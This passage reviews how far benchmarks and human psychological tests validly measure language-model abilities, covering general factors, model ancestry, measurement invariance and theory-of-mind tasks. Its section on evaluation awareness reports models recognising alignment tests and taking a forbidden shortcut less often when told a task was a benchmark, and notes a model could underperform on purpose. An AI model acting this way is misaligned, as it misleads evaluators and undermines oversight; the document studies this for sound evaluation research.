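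Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. They used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a reference answer, and free answers that another language model grades. In a regression, the coefficient was .275 for a shared format and .138 for a shared concept. When the researchers only distinguished benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the coefficient rose to .526 for format and fell to about zero for concept.

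The second result is weaker than it looks because format and concept almost coincide in this part of the study. Only refusal benchmarks used a language model as grader, and all but one of them did. The regression can therefore separate format from concept only through that one multiple-choice refusal test and the similarity between reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. Choosing between two options may also be a different skill from turning down a request. A better test would put the same refusal questions to the same models in all three formats.

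The researchers also examined BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95 per cent interval .07 to .23).

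This is a good reason not to treat BBQ accuracy as a pure measure of bias, particularly since it is often the only bias result companies publish for a new model. But this does not show that BBQ misses bias altogether, because the other bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a good test of bias might not correlate with them.

### Two unrelated skills and one cause

The table below shows eight invented models with their scores in translation and arithmetic.

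| Model | Size | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 30 | 30 |
| B | Small | 30 | 50 |
| C | Small | 50 | 30 |
| D | Small | 50 | 50 |
| E | Large | 60 | 60 |
| F | Large | 60 | 80 |
| G | Large | 80 | 60 |
| H | Large | 80 | 80 |

Translation and arithmetic skill are unrelated among the small models, and also among the large ones. But across all eight models, the two skills correlate at .69. Each skill has a variance of 325, of which 225 comes from the gap between small and large models and 100 from differences between models of the same size. The covariance between the skills is also 225, all of it due to size, so the correlation is 225/325.

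If the researcher subtracts the average score for each model size from the models' scores, the correlation disappears. The same would happen if the first four models dated from 2024 and the others from 2026. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Subtracting the effect of size shows that the correlation comes from size, but not how size produces it. The large models may have a single general ability that helps with both translation and arithmetic, or they may have improved at each separately. Both explanations fit the table. A researcher who removes the effect of size may therefore be removing a confounder or a real difference in general ability.

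### Removing the effect of size

Kearns studied a much larger set of models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He compared the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to work out what shape a piece of drawing code would produce.

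The average rank correlation between tasks was .64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve relating each task's scores to model size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When he correlated the variation in scores that the curves didn't explain, the average fell to .48. This is about what we would expect if size accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in every task, since (.64 − .30) / (1 − .30) = .49. Size clearly contributes to the correlations, but most of the average correlation remains after accounting for it.

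An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks had in common. Size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size and proposed a **structured capabilities model** instead. It has two parts:

η_k = w_k log(n) + u_k

y_i = λ_i1 η_1 + … + λ_i5 η_5 + ε_i.

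In the first equation, η_k is one of five hidden capabilities, n is the model's number of parameters, and u_k is the part of the capability that size does not explain. In the second, the score y_i on task *i* depends on the five capabilities, each with its own loading, and on an error specific to the task, so size can raise a score only by raising a capability.

Kearns also rescaled the scores, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent and random guessing gets some answers right. Apart from constants for each task, the rescaled score is log[(s − c) / (1 − s)], where s is the share of right answers and c is the share expected from guessing. With four options, a rise from 30 to 35 per cent then counts nearly three times as much as a rise from 60 to 65 per cent.

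In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance. The largest was most strongly linked to simple tasks, such as counting objects. The second was most strongly linked to tasks involving sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes. The third was mostly present in the biggest AI models and mattered for tracking objects as people swap them.

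Kearns argues that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. But the factor also broke up when he used the rescaled scores and left size out, with the three largest factors accounting for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Rescaling the scores therefore caused the breakup. The new factors may also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

The new model does not clearly predict better, either. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the scores on it, first from the capabilities in his model and then from the principal components that other researchers had used. His model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average squared error was 1.16 against 1.47. But a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = .64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. Kearns makes a good case for including size in such models,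 but a weaker case that there is no general factor.

### Removing the effect of release date

Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood in July 2026. They covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, which are models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

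The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance among these 96. After Zhu removed the part of each score that rose steadily with release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

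*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by Krakauer, reports a similar pattern in 19 models and five benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance before adjustment for release date and 77 per cent after. Release date thus explains part of the common factor in both studies, but a large factor remains.

Krakauer also removed the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −.24. He took this as a sign of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. However, the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation about −.25 whatever the benchmarks measure. The correlation of +.59 left between competition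 mathematics and graduate-level science is more interesting, though 19 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Do tests of practical work measure something separate?

Zhu's "economic" benchmarks, such as GDPval, in which judges compare models' answers to professional tasks, did not form a separate factor. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variance than random numbers would, and only one factor did. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. But so did a general knowledge test (loading .69) and a programming test that Zhu had not classed as economic (.82), so "economic ability" would be a poor name for that factor.

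Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The models' average score on those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, 0.048 on average, so the improvement was not specific to economic tests.

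These figures come from ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that discourages extreme weights. With two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split cases into smaller groups, the three factors predicted worse than the average did, and the squared error was higher by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear methods predicted better overall, which is a reason to prefer their results. But the three factors' advantage was small and reversed when the prediction method changed, so it is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure several abilities.

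The gain could also have come from benchmarks that closely resemble each other. Two of the twelve belong to the Terminal-Bench family, and another two have an agent serve simulated customers. A prediction with three factors can give extra weight to the benchmark most similar to the hidden one, while a plain average weights them all equally. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

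### What might the common factor be?

Newer models tend to have better training data, better methods and more computing power, all of which may make them more capable in general. Adjusting for release date or size therefore probably removes some real differences in capability. It also leaves other common causes in place, so the factor that remains may be larger or smaller than the true general ability.

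Training is one such cause. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. A company that improves its data for mathematics, law and programming in the same year will produce a model that is better at all three, even if progress in one does nothing for the others. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance among 591 models, and they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. The difference matters most for unfamiliar work, where a general ability should help and broad practice may not.

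A shared method probably explains less of the correlation. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, so skill with that format could have raised every correlation. But Zhu's benchmarks ranged from science questions to multi-step agent tasks, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Researchers can rule out rival explanations one at a time. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance. When the study removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the share fell only to 76.8 per cent, so the creativity scores did not just measure reasoning. The factor could still come from differences in model size, release date or training.

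An experiment could show more than any of these adjustments. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except for extra mathematics in one, and see whether that copy also improves at law or translation. If only its mathematics improved, a general ability would be a less likely explanation of why the scores usually rise together. Without such experiments, the correlations support the claim that some models are better than others across a wide range of tests, but they do not show that a single capability makes them better.

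### Models with the same ancestors

The usual statistics assume that test-takers are independent. This is roughly true of strangers in a memory study but not of language models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from one published model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Developers made them by training Qwen 2.5-7B further on new material or averaging its parameters with those of other models.

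Related models make a sample look more informative than it is. The weakest correlation between any two of Kearns's tasks was .11, which is statistically significant if the 4,395 models are treated as independent, because the standard error is then about .015. But the leaderboard's models had just 64 distinct architectures. In the extreme case where models with the same architecture were copies, the standard error would be about .125, and a correlation of .11 could easily be chance. The actual standard error is somewhere between .015 and .125.

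A large family of models can also distort the correlations themselves. If one popular model happens to be good at both arithmetic and sarcasm, a hundred descendants that inherit both strengths will make the two skills look connected.

Researchers have tried to correct for related models in several ways. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates. Desai and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the correlations by resampling whole model families instead of single models. *AGC-Bench* drew 60 of its 83 models at random 500 times and found a stable factor each time, but this doesn't correct for related models, because random draws will usually include several members of the same large families.

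Even models from different families may not be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models and estimated their ancestry from their outputs. After controlling for ancestry, it found that similarity in how two models generate text still helped predict whether they would fail together. The 31 families in Desai and colleagues' sample are therefore probably equivalent to fewer than 31 independent test-takers, and intervals that account only for families are likely to be too narrow.

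## Whether tests made for people are valid for AI systems

Researchers often give language models tests that psychologists designed for people, and then compare the scores. The comparison is fair only if the test works the same way in both groups. Psychometricians call this condition **measurement invariance**:

P(X | η, group) = P(X | η).

Here X is the score, η is the capacity, and the group is either people or programs. The equation means that if we know a test-taker's capacity, learning its group doesn't help us predict its score. Test-takers with equal capacity therefore have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. Digit span seems to fail this condition even between groups of people who speak different languages.

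### Equal scores from different memories

Suppose a woman reads a list of 20 words and recalls 14. A simple program also gets 14, because each word has six letters and the program saves the list in a file that holds only 84 characters. The table shows how the two might do on other versions of the test.

| Version of the test | Woman | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated six-letter words | 14 | 14 |
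| 20 six-letter words on one theme | 17 | 14 |
| The first list, a day later | 5 | 14 |
| 20 unrelated twelve-letter words | 13 | 7 |

A woman and a computer program might both score 14 on a test of memory for words. Her score depends on how well she takes in, retains and recalls the words, while the program's depends on the size of the file it stores them in. Someone who knew only the scores would wrongly expect the program to forget words overnight.

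Even if a test measures the same capacity in people and AI systems, equal scores can hide unequal capacities. In an invented test of memory for a list of words, each unit of capacity adds four words to anyone's score. With no capacity, a person would get 2 words by guessing, while a program would get 10 because half the list was in its training data. A person with a capacity of 3 and a program with a capacity of 1 would both score 14. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong invariance from a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only that the capacity affect scores equally strongly in each group. This test has metric invariance, so a gain of four words reflects the same gain in capacity for a person as for a program. It lacks strong invariance because the two would score differently with no capacity, so a researcher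 can't use it to decide which has the better memory.

Many questionnaires contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with people on 29 questionnaires. Scores on opposite sets of statements correlated at −.69 to −.82 in people but at +.61 to +.81 in models. Habits of responding, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. When a correlation changes sign, the questionnaire is clearly not measuring the same thing in both groups. Small departures from strict invariance may do little harm, and some researchers who compare cultures consider it too demanding.

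### Chocolate, popcorn and a cat in a box

The longest-running argument about giving human tests to language models is over **theory of mind**, the ability to work out what others believe, know or want. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to distinguish what Sally believes from where the marble is. In another, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the child has to work out what someone who has read only the label will think is inside.

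In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind tasks. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the model got 93 per cent right, about as many as a nine-year-old. Kosinski argued that psychologists had to accept either that language models now had theory of mind or that the standard tests did not measure it.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, or no longer had a reason for one. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer that was correct for the original stories.

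| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read the label | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved a cat from a basket to a box | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

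Ullman rejects Kosinski's dilemma. He argues that a false-belief task can be valid for children but poor for a language model, because we have reason to think they reach the answer in different ways. Few four-year-olds have encountered hundreds of stories about Sally and Anne, as a model may have in training, so a child who answers correctly has probably worked it out. Ullman is in effect denying measurement invariance, the assumption that the task measures the same capacity in both groups.

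Ullman also argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 questions like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261, it has scored over 99 per cent without having learned to multiply. This argument is strongest when the altered problem is no harder than the original, as with the transparent bag, because many people who understand multiplication would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

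Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) responded to Ullman in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by altering the transparent-bag story in small steps. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is inside. Theory of mind includes knowing that people believe what they see, so this failure still suggests a weakness in theory of mind, even if the models lacked only common sense about containers and could otherwise reason about beliefs.

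Kosinski replied with 40 new false-belief tasks, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). An assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the tasks, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as a six-year-old. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on a range of theory of mind tests, but also that adults sometimes fail altered versions of such tests. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

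### What newer models can do

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, did better than adults on one false-belief task (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, eds., 2026, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*). In the task, a girl leaves her violin in a blue container, and while she is away her sister moves it and rearranges all four containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100 per cent that the girl would look in the blue container first, while adults in an earlier study gave 59 to 71 per cent. The adults also thought she was more likely to look in the violin's true location when they knew where it was, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias.

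The missing bias suggests that GPT-5 reaches its answers differently from people, but not that it lacks theory of mind. A calculator doesn't make the arithmetic mistakes people make, but it still adds correctly. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer, it mentioned published findings about such tasks in its written reasoning in 46 to 62 per cent of cases. This is more worrying, because a model that has learned from the research on a test is in a very different position from a child who has never heard of it.

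Researchers have also made the questions harder by nesting one belief inside another, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such questions are often easier than they look. If everyone watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines what they all think, however many names the question contains. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four nested beliefs needed a separate event for each belief. For 85 per cent, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location.

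You et al. therefore wrote stories in which each additional belief depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of questions about these stories that models answered correctly without special prompting.

| Nested beliefs | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 33.0 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
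| 5 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 21.9 |

The slight rise at the end may come from another shortcut. In these stories the deepest belief usually depends on an early event, so a model can sometimes answer correctly by naming an early location.

People also found the questions hard, answering 6.7 per cent correctly when there were four nested beliefs, compared with 41.7 per cent on similar questions that allowed shortcuts. Since adults who have theory of mind often fail these questions, the models' low scores do not show that the models lack it. The scores do show that the models' success on simple stories does not extend to complicated ones.

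### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A test score can overstate competence if the test-taker has memorized the answers or found a shortcut, and can understate it if something irrelevant to the capacity lowers their performance.

An extra space in a prompt can change a model's answer. After the story about the transparent bag, Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a sentence to complete about what Sam loves eating. The model favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58 per cent to 36. With an earlier version of the prompt, which had an extra space between two sentences, it favoured "chocolate" by 53 per cent to 39. The space has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs, so a researcher who tried only one version, whichever it was, could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

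Instructions can substantially change a model's score. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. As the employee, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far less than people did. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, and used that prediction to select the best reply, it earned 27.8, not significantly different from what people earned. The lower score therefore underestimated what GPT-4.1 could do with help, though the higher one may overestimate what it can do alone, because the researchers told it what to predict and selected the reply for it.

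Written reasoning has a similar effect. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested 28 models on a game about objects hidden in containers. In each round, a model could tell another player what a container held, ask a player about it, or pass. To choose well, it had to keep track of who had been in the room when each object moved. When they had to answer at once, some recent models tracked what others believed as well as people did, but none did notably better than chance at recognizing that it lacked information itself. When they could write out their reasoning first, several recent models matched people at recognizing this too.

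Whether a model should be allowed to write out its reasoning during a test depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company that will let the model reason before it acts should test it that way. Ackerman also wanted to know whether models could track characters' beliefs without notes, since a model that writes can copy out parts of the story and prompt itself towards the answer. One result suggests that some could. Adding more changes in what a character knew made the models less accurate, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect. If longer stories had simply confused the models, both additions should have lowered accuracy.

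In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines must be fair to both, and Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have argued similarly about language models. By this standard, several recent comparisons are unfair to people. In the study by You and colleagues, participants could not reread the stories while answering, while the models had the full text. Sohail and colleagues gave people four seconds to choose but set no such limit for the models. Ackerman had only ten human participants, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, and used them only to check that the tasks were clear and could be done.

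A test does not have to be identical for people and models to be fair. A researcher comparing how well they reason about nested beliefs should let people reread the story, because memory for its details is irrelevant to that comparison. But if she wants to know who would follow a fast conversation better, she should keep the limits on rereading and time, because memory and speed are part of the construct.

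### When a model recognizes a test

A different problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation awareness in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Recent models show it often. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

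Testers want to use a model's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in ordinary use. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good results may be due to that suspicion. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model will probably recognize those as well. Looking only at the cases where the model mentions no suspicion isn't enough either. About 40 of every 1,000 tests would be such cases, and even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could be as high as 7 per cent. The model might also have recognized some of those tests without mentioning it.

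A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about how much it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to an earlier model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

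This work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the tester wanted. Still, a tester who saw only the 7 per cent would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats without the line. Even the 34 per cent might understate cheating in ordinary use, since the model may sometimes have suspected a test without being told.

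A model's awareness that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of what it tends to do. A model that proves a hard theorem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. A poor result is less conclusive, because a model that recognized the test could deliberately do badly.

### Starting from a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben argues that researchers should use the nomological account to define terms like "reasoning" or "theory of mind" before they build a test.

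1. People who read that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Researchers who use the word need to show that these expectations are justified.
2. The causal account asks too much, because it is very hard to show that a capability exists inside a model.
3. The inferential account provides no theory of what reasoning is.
4. A nomological network does provide one, without requiring proof that reasoning exists as a separate thing inside the model.

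Freiesleben proposes starting the network from the **Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory**, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three levels: narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence; broad abilities above them, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and visual processing; and a general factor at the top. A researcher would build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, combine them into a score for each broad ability, and check whether models' scores correlate as the theory predicts. For instance, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores.

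Freiesleben knows that a theory of human minds may not fit language models, and he expects researchers to revise it. He also advises them to suspect the benchmark first when a prediction fails, because so many benchmarks are poorly designed. That is reasonable now, but it could delay revising the theory for too long. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all others, so a prediction that two abilities are unrelated will often fail. If researchers blame the benchmarks every time, they will never find out whether models' abilities are organized differently from people's. They should decide beforehand which results would make them change the theory.

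The second step is weaker than it was when Freiesleben wrote. He argued that research on the inner workings of models had mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as addition. Since then, Sahin, Webb and Frankland have studied how two freely available models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, answer false-belief questions (*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, 2026). They looked at attention heads, small components that move information between parts of a text. They copied one head's output at a time from one story into another and measured how far the answer shifted.

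One group of attention heads in Qwen detected whether a belief no longer matched the facts, and another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The first group also detected mismatches in stories about an out-of-date photograph and in code where a saved copy of a list no longer matched the original. When the researchers extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories and added it to these heads during belief stories, it pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the signal from the belief stories did.

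In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The task requires keeping track of an outdated belief, and a mechanism that also works for photographs can do that, although someone who thinks theory of mind requires a special mechanism for beliefs could say that Qwen's correct answers come from something else. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms for beliefs alone.

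Researchers can find out what causes a model's answers, even on a test of "theory of mind". This doesn't fully satisfy the causal account, because explaining how one model answers does not explain why another model scores higher. But it does show that the choice between accounts is less stark than Freiesleben suggests. A network can include predictions about what happens when someone alters part of a model, and testing those predictions often provides better evidence than another correlation.

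In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a list of what to test, whereas Freiesleben would use it to predict how scores should correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on ten broad abilities that count equally towards a total. Testing all ten helps prevent construct underrepresentation, since a system can't reach a full score by excelling at mathematics and knowledge alone.

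The total is harder to interpret. A system that is perfect at five abilities and incapable of the other five would get 50 per cent, and so would one that gets half marks on all ten. The first profile would be extraordinary in a person. People who are good at one ability tend to be good at the others, so a person's total is a fair guide to each ability. A model's total is a poor guide if its abilities are as uneven as some studies suggest. Freiesleben cites *A Definition of AGI* as one of the studies in which models appear very good at reasoning but very bad at working memory.

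If that result holds up, it conflicts with the human theory, but correlations alone can't show whether the theory or the tests are wrong. Researchers could investigate this with reasoning problems that require a solver to keep track of two, four or eight intermediate results without written notes. If models with low working-memory scores got worse faster than high-scoring models as the number rose, that would support the human theory. If the low-scoring models did just as well with eight results as with two, either the memory test was measuring something else or the models were reasoning in a way that doesn't need what people call working memory.
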